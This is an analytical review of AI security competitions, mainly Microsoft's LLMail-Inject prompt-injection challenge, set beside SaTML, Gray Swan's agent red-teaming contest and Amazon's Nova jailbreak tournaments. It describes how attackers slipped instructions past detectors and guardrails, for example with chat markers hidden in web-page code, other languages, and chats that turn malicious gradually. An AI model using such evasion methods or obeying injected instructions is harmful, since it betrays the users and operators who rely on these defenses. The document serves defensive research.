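The organizers explained the defenses but kept some settings secret, including the name of the email tool. They also deleted that name from incoming emails, so guessing it didn't help participants. An email had to describe the action in other words and leave the model to work out which tool to call. The rules barred Microsoft employees and members of the two partner institutions, the people most likely to know the hidden details.

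After each entry, Microsoft returned a yes-or-no flag for every condition the attack had to meet, so a team could learn that its email had triggered the tool even though a detector had caught it. Contestants could therefore first find an instruction that the model followed, then disguise it until the detector missed it. A real product would give an attacker less feedback, because it would normally remove a flagged email before the model processed it, and the sender would not find out whether the instruction would have worked.

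Contestants could submit to any sub-level in any order, and each defense in the stacked setting also appeared on its own with the same scenario and model. A team whose email failed against the full stack could therefore try it on the single-defense sub-levels to find out which detector was responsible.

However, the contest never showed attackers the assistant's reply, which they might see in practice. In MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the grand prize winner says he would have liked to read it, because "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". That criticism is fair if anybody can sign up for the product. An attacker with an account can email themselves and see what the assistant does, although they may not be told what a hidden detector decided.

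Each entry was also limited to one email, which ruled out attacks that spread an instruction over several messages or begin with harmless correspondence.

A team could submit once a minute, which allowed up to 80,640 entries over the 56 days of the first phase. Few teams can have come near that limit. MSRC counted 621 participants in 224 teams at the end of the phase, which works out at about 1,650 entries per team, or 30 a day. (Abdelnabi and colleagues give larger totals of 839 participants and 292 teams, which may include people who joined for the second phase.)

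The rules on automation were less clear. The organizers let teams submit through a programming interface and supplied example code, but the official rules prohibited "any automated system". They presumably allowed a script that sent emails written by a person, but may not have allowed a program that wrote and tested its own attacks. The rate limit alone wouldn't have stopped such a program. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, which used up to 800 queries per case, would have needed about 13 hours for a full run on one sub-level. So the contest is mainly evidence about what people can do by hand, perhaps with some help from software.

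The organizers also fixed the random seed for sampling the models' responses. A failed email would therefore tend to fail again if a team resubmitted it unchanged, so teams had to revise their text instead of sending the same email until it worked. This matters when comparing the contest with tests that sample many replies to one prompt, where repetition alone can produce a success.

### How the scoring directed effort

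Teams earned points for the first successful entry on each sub-level, and the number of points depended on how early they solved it and how many other teams did too. The first team to solve a sub-level started with 40,000 points, the second with 5% fewer, and so on down to a floor of 30,000, which applied from the seventh team onward. The organizers then multiplied every solver's points by 0.85 for each team that had solved the sub-level:

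points = max(30,000, 40,000 × 0.95^i) × 0.85^n,

where i is the number of teams that solved it earlier and n is the total number that solved it. The second factor matters far more than the first.

| Teams that solved the sub-level | Points for the first | Points for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| 5 | 17,748 | 14,456 |
| 10 | 7,875 | 5,906 |
| 20 | 1,550 | 1,163 |
| 50 | 12 | 9 |

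The only team to solve a sub-level earned as much from it as a late solver would have earned from 29 sub-levels each solved by 20 teams. Teams competing for the prizes, which ranged from $1,000 to $4,000, therefore had a strong reason to work on sub-levels that no other team could solve.

This makes the contest a better test of the hard sub-levels than a flat scoring rule would have, but it also complicates comparisons between defenses. If the best teams spent most of their time on the hardest sub-levels and casual teams stayed on the easy ones, the team success rate on a hard sub-level would be higher than for a random selection of participants. The true difference in difficulty would then be larger than the success rates suggest.

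The scoring also discouraged sharing, since each additional solver reduced every earlier solver's points by 15%. Unlike in the contest that Nasr and colleagues describe, a team gained nothing by breaking the same sub-level twice, so the success rate per entry mostly reflects the long search for a first success.

### Results of the first phase

The organizers had planned to end the contest on January 20, 2025, but MSRC had announced that they might extend it if at least 10% of the 40 sub-levels still had fewer than four solvers by then. They extended it by two weeks, so at least four sub-levels probably still had fewer than four solvers after six weeks.

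Teams made 370,724 submissions in total, of which about 3,000 (0.8%) met every condition for success. Other figures from Abdelnabi and colleagues give a rough idea of where the rest failed. 11% of submissions (some 41,000) triggered the email tool, and 59% of those (some 24,000) had the right address and content. An email has to reach the model before it can trigger the tool, so the only remaining condition for these 24,000 was to evade detection, and only about one in eight did.

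Teams that had found a working instruction kept sending it in new disguises until one got through, and each failed disguise counts as another catch for the detector, so seven eighths should not be taken as the detectors' recall. A detector that delayed each team for a long time and then failed would score very well on this measure.

The number of submissions a team made before its first success is a better measure of effort. It was about 89 for the text classifier and about 506 for the LLM judge, more than five times as many. At one submission a minute, that is an hour and a half against the classifier and eight and a half hours against the judge, though writing the emails took longer. Either delay might be enough for a company that can block a sender after twenty suspicious emails, but if the company can't link the attempts to one person, the judge adds a working day to the attack.

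Both figures depend on a team's first success, so they leave out teams that never succeeded. If many teams gave up on the judge after 200 tries, the figure of 506 describes only the persistent or lucky teams, and a typical team would have needed more tries.

Many of the failures may also have occurred because teams made too few attempts. An average team that spread its 1,650 entries evenly over all 40 sub-levels would have made about 41 attempts on each, less than half the number that successful teams needed against the text classifier. The 60% of teams that solved the data-theft task behind a text filter should therefore be read as a lower limit on the share of determined teams that could solve it.

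According to MSRC, the top two teams on the leaderboard each solved 36 of the 40 sub-levels, and the next two solved 35. The winner, who competed alone, built his emails up in small steps and found this more effective than starting with long, complicated ones. The runners-up, from the security company Trend Micro, had experience building injection detectors and adjusted their attacks to how each of the two models distributes attention over a text. The third-placed contestant said that the challenge required little background knowledge and that he treated it as a puzzle.

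The fourth-placed contestant, also from Trend Micro, gave an account that helps explain why a stack of defenses is harder to beat than its parts. His main method was to insert the special markers that separate turns in a chat, which made the model more likely to obey but also made the attack easier for the LLM judge to detect. He responded by hiding the markers among web-page code, which is full of similar symbols, and also tried other languages and random changes to the text. An attacker who faces both the model and the judge needs wording strong enough to sway the model but mild enough to get past the judge, and each further detector narrows the choice.

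No team solved the whole challenge, but the best ones came close. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, and the prize pool was $10,000. Most combinations of these published defenses didn't withstand a capable person with a few weeks to work on them.

### What the organizers changed

On March 13, 2025, the organizers opened a second phase called Re:LLMail-Inject, with $6,000 for the top three teams. They kept two of the four scenarios and offered 24 sub-levels. MSRC announced seven changes to the assistant and its defenses. Some of these changes were based more on the first phase than others.

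| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases | Successful first-phase submissions |
| New instructions for the LLM judge | First-phase attacks that had evaded the judge |
| The latest version of Prompt Shields | Newer model |
| TaskTracker rebuilt on newer language models | Newer model |
| Sanitization of incoming emails | General hardening |
| New system prompt for the assistant | General hardening |
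| New wording of the user's request | General hardening |

Only the first two changes clearly depended on attacks from the first phase. The organizers could have made the other five without holding a contest, by waiting a few months for better models and tightening their prompts.

The groups aren't perfectly distinct. Sanitization means removing or neutralizing suspicious parts of a text before the model reads it. If the organizers used it to strip out chat markers, they were countering a method that had worked well in the first phase, but careful developers strip such markers anyway. Microsoft might also have used contest data to train the newer Prompt Shields, although MSRC describes it only as the latest model.

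Both prompt changes encouraged the model not to follow instructions in emails. Changing the user's request is an unusual defense, because real users write their own requests and won't remember to add a warning about injections. A company's software could add the warning automatically, with a similar effect. Still, the changed request gave the second-phase assistant a different task, in addition to its better protection.

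### How the blocklist works

A plain blocklist stops exact copies and nothing else, so an attacker can get past it by changing one word. The organizers wanted theirs to catch paraphrases too, and they used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how similar a text must be before the filter blocks it. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sentence s from a successful first-phase attack and have a paraphrasing engine, which is a program that rewords text, produce n versions of it.
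2. Convert the sentence and its paraphrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Measure the distance from s to each paraphrase.
3. Use these distances to set a threshold τ for this particular sentence.
4. Block any new text whose distance from s is at most τ.

Each sentence gets its own threshold because paraphrases of some sentences stay close to the original, while paraphrases of others spread widely. A single threshold for the whole list would either miss many of the widely spread paraphrases or block harmless text near the sentences whose paraphrases stay close.

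The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the engine writes 99 paraphrases of a sentence, and the organizers set τ to the 95th smallest of their distances. If the same engine writes one more, nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, so its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it falls within the threshold is therefore at least 95%. In general, a threshold at the k-th smallest of n distances catches the next paraphrase with probability at least k/(n + 1).

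The notation in Abdelnabi and colleagues' description has a problem. In conformal prediction, α is normally the share of misses that the user will tolerate, so the method catches at least 1 − α. Abdelnabi and colleagues set α = 1, which under that convention would guarantee catching at least 0% of paraphrases. Their inequality for the guarantee also doesn't appear to match their definition of the threshold.

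The method makes sense if α is instead the share of generated paraphrases that the threshold must cover. Setting α = 1 then puts τ at the largest distance among them, so the blocklist catches every paraphrase the engine produced. This is most likely the intended meaning, since MSRC says the blocklist was designed to catch paraphrases of successful submissions. Even then, with n generated paraphrases, the guaranteed probability of catching a new one is n/(n + 1) (99% for 99 paraphrases) rather than 100%, because the new one could be further away than all the others.

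The guarantee covers only paraphrases that the chosen engine produces in the same way as the ones used to set the threshold. A contestant doesn't sample from that engine. Someone who knows about the blocklist will try to get as far from the old wording as possible while keeping its effect on the model, for example by switching languages or telling a different story around the same request. The rank argument fails for such a text because it isn't interchangeable with the 99 paraphrases.

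Even an attacker who used the same engine could get past the filter by trying repeatedly. If the filter catches 99% of the engine's paraphrases, the chance that at least one of 100 independent paraphrases gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That paraphrase might no longer work on the model, but the attacker would learn that from the flags.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmless email either. MSRC calls the blocklist "high-precision", meaning that nearly everything it blocks should be an attack, but the rank argument only concerns how many paraphrases it catches, so precision has to be measured on real email. Setting each threshold at the largest paraphrase distance makes the blocked region as wide as the paraphrases allow. Attack emails also contain ordinary sentences, such as greetings and thanks, and if any of these are on the list, harmless messages will match them. A longer list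 also makes it more likely that a harmless sentence falls too close to an entry.

Whatever its exact error rates, the blocklist was useful for the contest because it made participants write something new. The second-phase submissions were therefore a better sample of attacks that the defenders had not collected before.

### Results of the second phase

Teams made 90,916 submissions during the five-week second phase. Some still got past the defenses, and Abdelnabi and colleagues later used those emails to catalog attack techniques. But no team succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defenses were combined.

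This is the strongest result for the defenders in either phase. The attackers knew what kinds of defenses the stack contained, and some had spent weeks on its predecessor. If the scoring rules stayed the same, the only team to break one of these sub-levels would have earned close to the maximum score. A lack of interest is therefore unlikely to explain why no team succeeded.

How much security the challenge demonstrates depends on how hard people tried, and the submission totals don't show that. The 24 sub-levels averaged about 3,800 submissions each. Those with GPT-4o-mini and the full stack of defenses may have attracted more because they were valuable, or fewer because teams saw no progress and gave up on them. The same sub-levels would have been a harder test if attackers could have seen the assistant's replies, or used an automated search with no limit on entries.

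The result also reflects all of the defenses together. GPT-4o-mini had been trained to resist injections, the prompts had changed, and an attack could succeed only if the blocklist and all three detectors missed the email.

### The cost in false alarms

Each detector in a stack can add false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the combined rate of false alarms on 1,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse in 2001. The stacked detectors flagged 10% of them. Given the sample size, the true false-alarm rate for this kind of email is probably between 8% and 12%.

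Three classifiers, each held to a false-positive rate of 5%, would together flag 5% of harmless email if they always made the same mistakes and 15% if their mistakes never overlapped. The measured combined rate was 10%, so a developer who wants to keep the whole stack below 5% has to set a stricter limit for each classifier, and will miss more attacks.

If a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless emails, and these errors are independent, a summary of ten harmless emails has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including at least one flagged message. An assistant that refused to answer whenever an email was flagged would fail on about two out of three such requests. One that silently dropped flagged emails would give an incomplete summary just as often, and the user might not notice.

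Most of the alarms would also be false. If one email in a thousand were an attack and the stack caught them all, it would flag about 100 harmless messages for each attack. A person checking the flagged emails would soon expect them all to be harmless, and might release the attack with the rest.

The 10% rate describes the versions of the detectors that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran on the Enron emails. Between the phases, the organizers replaced Prompt Shields, rebuilt TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions and added the blocklist, and any of these changes could have raised or lowered that rate. For example, new instructions that make the judge flag more disguised requests could easily make it flag more genuine requests from colleagues for office chores. The 10% and the second phase's zero describe a single trade-off between protection and false alarms only if both come from the same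 versions of the detectors.

The choice of test emails matters too. The Enron emails are more than twenty years old, and a present-day inbox contains more newsletters, automatic notices and security warnings, many of which tell the reader to click, confirm or forward something. Detectors that look for instructions might flag these messages more often than the Enron emails. A company could test this by running the stack on a sample of its own mail for a week without blocking anything, and counting the legitimate emails that would have been blocked.

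## Other competitions, and who was allowed to change what

Many security competitions run in phases, rounds or waves, but a new phase doesn't always bring a new defense. Organizers may start a new phase to let attackers in, to add tasks, or to give developers time to repair faults, even if nobody attacks the repaired systems afterward. Whether a competition can show that an update helped depends on who could change what, and when.

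### Competitions in which only the attackers adapted

SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a capture-the-flag competition in 2024. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe the rules in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Each defending team had to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its standing instructions, while other teams tried to extract it. A defense could combine extra instructions, a short program that edited the chatbot's replies, and a second language model that edited them again. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B.

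A chatbot that refuses every request never leaks its secret, so the organizers also tested each defense on ordinary requests. Teams submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted 44 after this test.

Attackers could first test each defense freely on random practice secrets. They then had a limited number of scored attempts at a fixed secret. They saw the chatbot's replies but no description of the defense. In LLMail-Inject, by contrast, participants knew how the defenses worked but never saw a reply.

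Attackers broke every defense at least once. Only 4% of the 137,063 chats yielded a secret, but those chats include the attackers' experiments. The chats cover 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defense, and the team got the secret in 610 (51%) of them. On average, about 27 teams tried each defense and 14 broke it.

The best attacks used what the teams had learned from the replies. All three winning defenses put fake secrets into the instructions as decoys. Attackers noticed the same wrong answers recurring, collected them, and told the model to disregard them. Some defenses changed the capitalization of the reply so that a leaked secret would be slightly wrong. Attackers got around this by asking for each character along with a description of it. Longer chats also succeeded more often, as 15% of successful chats contained four or more attacker messages, compared with about 6% of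 unsuccessful ones.

SaTML had two phases, but the defenders couldn't update their defenses in response to any of this because the organizers had closed submissions before the attacks began. The results are strong evidence that defenses made of instructions and filters fail against a few dozen motivated teams, but they don't show whether the defenders could have fixed these weaknesses after seeing the attacks.

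Two of the three winning attack teams had also built winning defenses. Debenedetti and colleagues report that participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams' defenses would resemble their own. Attackers could therefore guess much of a defense without a description of it.

#### New tasks every week

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system. Participants could chat with an agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read. They saw feedback in real time but not the models' names.

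The challenge had four weekly waves. Each wave added new agent capabilities and new kinds of forbidden behavior for attackers to elicit, but the organizers did not update defenses in response to the attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the organizers put no separate defenses around the models. If attackers had succeeded less often in the fourth week than in the first, harder tasks would have been the most likely explanation.

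Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The published attack success rate is higher, averaging 12.7%, because it counts user sessions, and one session can presumably include several attempts. The rate was 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for direct chat. Attackers repeatedly got all 22 models to show every forbidden behavior, so a score that recorded only whether anyone had ever succeeded would have been 100% for every model.

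The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition and warn that this may have inflated o3's ASR. Suppose attackers need 100 failed sessions to discover a method that then works one time in five. If they run 100 more sessions on the same model, its ASR is 20 out of 200, or 10%. An equally vulnerable model added after the discovery would have an ASR of 20%. The paper's replay experiments make this explanation plausible, because attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

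The organizers also built a benchmark from the successful attacks, choosing up to five for each combination of model and behavior. With 22 models and 44 behaviors, the benchmark could have held 4,840 attacks. It has 4,700, so attackers had found five successful ones for nearly every combination. Replaying a single attack per behavior succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per behavior, most models failed on nearly all the behaviors. The organizers plan to keep the benchmark private and update its attacks through future competitions, but developers would have to update the models.

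The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues, with 10 models and five defenses, also let attackers adapt to defenses that stayed the same.

### Repairs that nobody attacked

In the contests described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), developers could respond to attacks only after the attacking had ended. The three contests, held in 2015 with 116 teams, involved ordinary software rather than AI. In one, teams wrote a program to keep an art gallery's security log, which outsiders should not be able to read or alter. In the other two, they wrote software for a cash machine and a bank, which had to communicate safely over a line controlled by an attacker.

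Each contest had three phases of about two weeks each. In the first, teams wrote their programs. In the second, other teams could download every qualifying program and its source code and look for faults. They had to prove each fault with a test case, which the organizers' software ran against both the program and a correct reference version. A program's developers lost four times as many points for a security failure as for an ordinary error.

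In the third phase, the developers received the reports and could repair their programs. This phase mainly served to count the faults correctly. If one repair made several test cases harmless, the organizers counted them as one fault and deducted points once. The organizers checked that each repair addressed a single fault, and teams that had reported the same fault split the points for it.

In the spring 2015 contest, attackers submitted 24,796 test cases, and the automatic check rejected 15,314 of them. Developers resolved 2,252 of the remaining 9,482 with 375 repairs, an average of six test cases per repair, so a count of successful attacks would have greatly overstated the number of separate faults. The rest may also include many duplicates that were never identified, because teams with no chance of a prize had little reason to repair anything.

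Prompt-injection contests have no equally good way to count faults. A repair to ordinary code usually changes a few lines, and a judge can tell in a minute or two what it fixes. When a developer retrains a filter and ten more attack emails fail, nobody can easily tell whether those emails exploited one weakness or ten.

No attackers returned after the repairs, so a team could block the reported test cases and leave a closely related fault open without losing points. The final score therefore measures the program as its developers first delivered it. As at SaTML, experience on both sides seems to have helped attackers. Teams that had also written a qualifying program were significantly more likely to find a security fault in another team's program.

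### A classifier retrained after every round

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed the contest's name and added the missing step. They wanted a classifier that flags offensive messages in a chat, including ones written to get past it. They trained the first version on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each round, paid crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on all the messages collected so far, and had the workers attack the new version.

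Workers could score up to five points and had two tries for each. After every message, they learned whether the classifier had flagged it. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the latest classifier and the original one. This condition made little difference, because fewer than 1% of the messages in the second and third rounds got past the latest classifier but not the original.

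| Round | What the latest classifier had trained on | Workers' average score out of 5 | Messages that got past both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia comments | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | The same, plus round 1 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 1.6 | 18.3% |
| 4, within a conversation | The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 2.89 | 76.8% |

Round 1 used only the original classifier. The decline over the first three rounds is evidence of a real gain, because the workers wrote new messages for each version and got feedback on them. The two measures also agree. If 31.1% of messages get through, a worker with two tries succeeds 1 − (1 − 0.311)² = 53% of the time, or 2.6 points out of five, close to the reported 2.56.

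In the fourth round, the workers had to continue a conversation. The classifier had only learned to judge single messages, and a reply that looks harmless alone can be cruel as an answer to what someone has just said. Workers did better than in the third round by either measure, but the published figures are inconsistent, since a 76.8% chance per message should produce a score of about 4.7, not 2.89. It is therefore unclear how much protection the classifier lost.

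The change of task also meant that no workers wrote single messages against the classifier from the third update, so only the first two updates were properly tested on the original task.

#### Two ways to score the updates

Dinan and colleagues also tested each classifier on messages from earlier rounds that they had kept out of its training. They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive). On first-round messages, F1 rose from 0 for the original classifier to 71.8 after the first update. The 0 reflects only how the messages were selected, since every offensive message in that test was one the original classifier had missed. The updated classifier scored 0 on second-round messages for the same reason, even though workers found it much harder to beat than the original. F1 on collected attacks therefore exaggerates how much the first update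 helped on old messages and doesn't show that it helped against new ones.

A comparison group helps separate the value of attack data from the value of more data. The researchers asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat. On third-round attacks, a classifier trained on 1,000 of these ordinary messages had an F1 of 12.3, compared with 32.1 for one trained on the 1,000 first-round attacks. Neither had been trained on third-round messages. The researchers had also selected the third-round messages for beating a classifier trained on first-round attacks, which should have lowered the attack-trained classifier's score. So training on attacks did help the classifier detect later attacks. But no workers attacked the classifiers trained on ordinary messages, so it is unclear how much of the drop in workers' scores ordinary data could have produced.

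The updates also made the classifier flag more comments overall. On Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85.3% for the original classifier to 73.3% for the version that workers faced in the third round, while recall rose from 81.5% to 85.4%. These figures imply that the later version wrongly flagged about 2.2 times as many harmless comments. Some of the improvement against attackers may therefore have come from a lower threshold for flagging any comment.

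With only two tries per point, the attackers had little opportunity to search. Because the points had no cash value, the crowdworkers also had less reason to persist than participants in a prize contest.

#### Similar loops in language understanding

Researchers used the same loop outside security. In Adversarial NLI, published in 2020, annotators spent three rounds writing sentences that led the current model to misjudge whether one statement follows from another. The researchers added these examples to the training data for the next round's model. They also switched to a stronger kind of model after the first round and added new kinds of text in the third, so the results don't isolate the effect of the new examples. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, extended the approach to several language tasks with no fixed number of rounds.

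In both projects, people wrote examples to find errors that would help improve the model, and they had nothing to gain from leaving a weakness unfixed. An attacker might instead save a weakness for later. The projects are precedents for updating a system between rounds, and Shirali and colleagues' theory fits them better than it fits a security contest.

### Attack programs against image classifiers

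The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held in 2018 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, let both defenders and attackers submit a new version once a day over about four months. Defenders submitted image classifiers, and attackers submitted programs that alter an image until a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes the design.

A 2017 competition gave attack programs no access to the classifiers, so the programs had to produce images that might fool any classifier. Brendel and colleagues thought such general attacks were much easier to defend against. In the 2018 competition, an attack program could query the classifier up to 1,000 times for each image. It received only the final label, without confidence scores or gradients.

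A classifier's score depends on how much an attack has to change an image to fool it. For a classifier m and an image s, let s_a be the altered image that attack a produces. The smallest change found is

D(m, s) = min over a of ‖s − s_a‖,

where the bars stand for the ordinary distance between the two images' pixel values, and the minimum covers the five best attacks in the competition. The classifier's score is the median of D over all test images, and higher is better. Taking the smallest change for each image follows the worst-case reasoning of security testing, but taking the median over images does not. If the most fragile 40% of images became even easier to attack, the median would stay the same.

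The organizers planned to choose a new top five attacks and top five classifiers every few weeks and to rescore all entries against them. An unchanged classifier's score could fall because a better attack had entered the top five. The leaderboard ranked classifiers fairly at any one time, since they all faced the same attacks, but scores from different months were not comparable.

For the final ranking, the organizers planned to freeze all entries and run them on 500 images that no participant had seen. The attack programs could still use their 1,000 queries to adapt each image, but the people who wrote them could no longer study the final classifiers and change their methods. The ranking measures resistance to a set of existing search programs, which is a less demanding test than having experts attack one classifier they know in detail.

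The rules also required a classifier to give the same answer whenever it received the same image. This ruled out defenses that use fresh randomness for every query, which in theory may reduce the advantage of moving last.

The winning classifier used the training method proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). That paper reports that the classifier placed first among about 2,000 submissions and that fooling it took changes 11.41% larger on average than fooling the runner-up. *Guessing Smart* (2018) presents the second-placed attack in the track where the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give. It reports that more than 60 teams competed and that most winning classifiers had been trained on altered images made using other models. Both papers describe where entries stood at the end of the competition. Neither compares a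 classifier before and after an update against attacks written in between, so they can't show how much the months of mutual adaptation improved the defenses.

### Tournaments between university teams

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge gave attackers and defenders time to revise their systems between tournaments. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that five university teams built automated attackers and five built AI coding assistants that were supposed to resist them. The attackers tried to get the assistants to write malicious or insecure code or explain how to carry out an attack, so the competition tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

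All the defending teams started with the same 8-billion-parameter coding model, according to the ACTION Institute, an AI security research institute with members on the winning defending team. The attacking programs held live, multi-turn conversations with the assistants.

The most detailed account of the rounds comes from one attacking team. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, describe a system that had several attack strategies and a planner to choose among them. Before each scored stage, attackers could probe the defenders to find out which strategies worked. The planner scored each strategy i as

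μ_i + c × √(ln n / n_i),

where μ_i is its success rate so far, n is the number of attempts with all strategies, n_i is the number with this strategy, and c is a constant. It always used the strategy with the highest score. The second term is large for strategies that the planner has rarely tried, which keeps it from giving up on one after a few unlucky attempts.

The team measured how much this feedback helped against models that didn't change. After 200 probing conversations, one version of the system kept rotating through its strategies for 200 more, and another used the planner. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the success rate was 29% with rotation and 65.5% with the planner. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was smaller, 78% versus 84%, because most of the strategies already worked well. The team's own automated judges, which scored these conversations, agreed with the labels on test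 examples a little under 80% of the time. Still, the difference on Claude is large, and it came entirely from choosing among existing strategies.

In the tournaments themselves, both sides had changed each time.

| Tournament | What the team had changed | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four strategies and no planner | 27.83% |
| 2 | Seven strategies, and the planner for choosing among them | 34.93% |
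| 3 | Refined strategies, and a second planner for choosing topics | 12.29% |

Horal and colleagues attribute the drop in the third tournament partly to more resilient defenders. This is reasonable, because the team did much worse than before despite having more experience and a more advanced system. But the team mostly refined its existing strategies, so its results would also have dropped sharply if the defenders had only learned to block the attacks from the second tournament. One attacking team's result can't show how the defenders would have coped with an entirely new strategy.

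The group of competing teams may also have changed. *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, a notice from CTU, the Czech university behind one of the defending teams, reports that only four defenders and four attackers reached the finals. If the third tournament was the final, one of the five defenders had left by then. Suppose an attacker succeeds 60% of the time against one defender and 25% of the time against each of the other four. Its average success rate is 32%, but that falls to 25% when the weakest defender leaves, even though no defense has improved.

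Data used to build a defense can also help an attacker, as the second tournament showed. The organizers had given defenders a collection of harmless requests for checking that their assistants remained useful. Horal and colleagues built conversations that began like those requests and gradually became malicious. Against one defender, their planner selected this strategy for most of its attacks. The team suspects that the defender had fitted its model too closely to the harmless requests, which made conversations in the same style harder to flag.

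Attackers learned from earlier rounds as well. Horal and colleagues trained their judge of malicious code on labeled conversations from the first two tournaments and seven practice rounds. The Nova attackers were at less of a disadvantage than those in LLMail-Inject, where the organizers had the complete record of first-phase attacks when they prepared the second phase, but each team of attackers had only its own results and whatever others had shared.

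A second edition began in December 2025. Its subject is trusted software agents, according to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds from March to August 2026, a final in September, and the announcement of the winners in October. Each team is also due to publish a paper on its methods. Because the series is longer, these papers could show whether defenders improve steadily or lose ground when attackers introduce a new method, if the teams report results for each opponent and not just averages.

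### The designs side by side

The table compares these competitions with LLMail-Inject. For the Adversarial Vision Challenge, it follows the published plan.

| Competition | When attackers could change their attacks | When defenders could change their defenses | What attackers saw | What the final score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML 2024 | Throughout the attack phase | Only before the attacks began | The chatbot's replies | How many teams broke a defense whose developers could not respond |
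| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Throughout | Never; the organizers added tasks each week | Live feedback from unnamed models | How often sessions against the models succeeded |
| Build It, Break It, Fix It | During the break phase | After the attacks had ended | Source code | How good the original program was, with duplicate faults merged where developers repaired them |
| Dinan and colleagues' dialogue experiment | In every round | After every round | Whether the classifier flagged each message | How often workers with two tries beat the latest classifier |
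| Adversarial NLI | In every round | After every round | The model's answer | How well a model handles examples that fooled earlier models |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge | Up to once a day | Up to once a day | The label, for up to 1,000 queries per image | How large a change the final attack programs needed to fool a classifier |
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge, 2024–2025 | Between tournaments, and by choosing strategies during them | Between tournaments | The assistants' replies, including in a probing stage | How the current attackers did against the current defenders |
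| LLMail-Inject | Throughout both phases | Once, between the phases | Which conditions each email met | Which teams solved the most valuable sub-levels in that phase |

In some contests, a low attack success rate can be evidence that defenders learned something general. The first three rounds of Dinan and colleagues' experiment provide such evidence because the workers' task stayed nearly the same while the classifier changed. The Nova results are suggestive but have several possible explanations. The other competitions either had no defense update, had no attacks after the update, or published final rankings that don't show the effect of an update.

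### Was LLMail-Inject the only one?

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare LLMail-Inject with ten other benchmarks and competitions. They describe it as the only one of the eleven with "two-sided adaptivity", in which attackers revise their attacks and the organizers strengthen the defenses in response. They acknowledge that participants in some other competitions, including SaTML, also submitted defenses.

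The claim holds for the entries covered here. SaTML's defenders could not respond once the attacks began, and the Agent Red Teaming Challenge changed its tasks rather than its defenses. Five other entries, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, are collections of tests built from templates. In the remaining three, HackAPrompt, Gandalf and b³, people attacked language models and could see whether they had succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues list all three as adaptive only for attackers.

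The comparison covers only prompt-injection benchmarks, though, and the claim would be false for security competitions in general. Dinan and colleagues retrained a classifier between rounds of human attacks more than five years before LLMail-Inject's second phase. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers and defenders could both revise their entries for months. The first Nova challenge was already under way when LLMail-Inject began.

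LLMail-Inject was new in combining an update between rounds with indirect prompt injection against an assistant that could act, and in releasing the attacks. Its attackers also had cash prizes, weeks to work and descriptions of the defenses, while Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers had two tries per point. But the older experiment provides clearer evidence about the value of learning from attacks, because each update retrained one classifier on the collected messages. Only two of the seven changes that Microsoft announced for LLMail-Inject's second phase clearly came from first-phase attacks.

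## How to compare results from two rounds

According to counts published by Abdelnabi and colleagues, about 15% of the distinct emails that participants submitted in the first phase of LLMail-Inject got the assistant to call its email tool, compared with about 10% in the second phase. The organizers strengthened the defenses between the phases, which may explain the drop. But a success rate can also fall because the attackers were less skilled or less persistent, or because they faced different tasks.

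Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem to a medical study that measures survival after three years under the old treatment and after two years under the new one. No sample size would make that comparison fair. They argue that comparing attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. In LLMail-Inject, a program checked the tool calls, which removes much of the concern about accuracy. It is much less clear whether the two phases measured comparable quantities.

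### Other reasons for the drop in LLMail-Inject

Even the 15% and 10% figures measure slightly different things. An email counts toward either figure if it triggered the tool on any sub-level where its author tried it. The first phase had 40 sub-levels and the second had 24, so a first-phase email had more chances to work.

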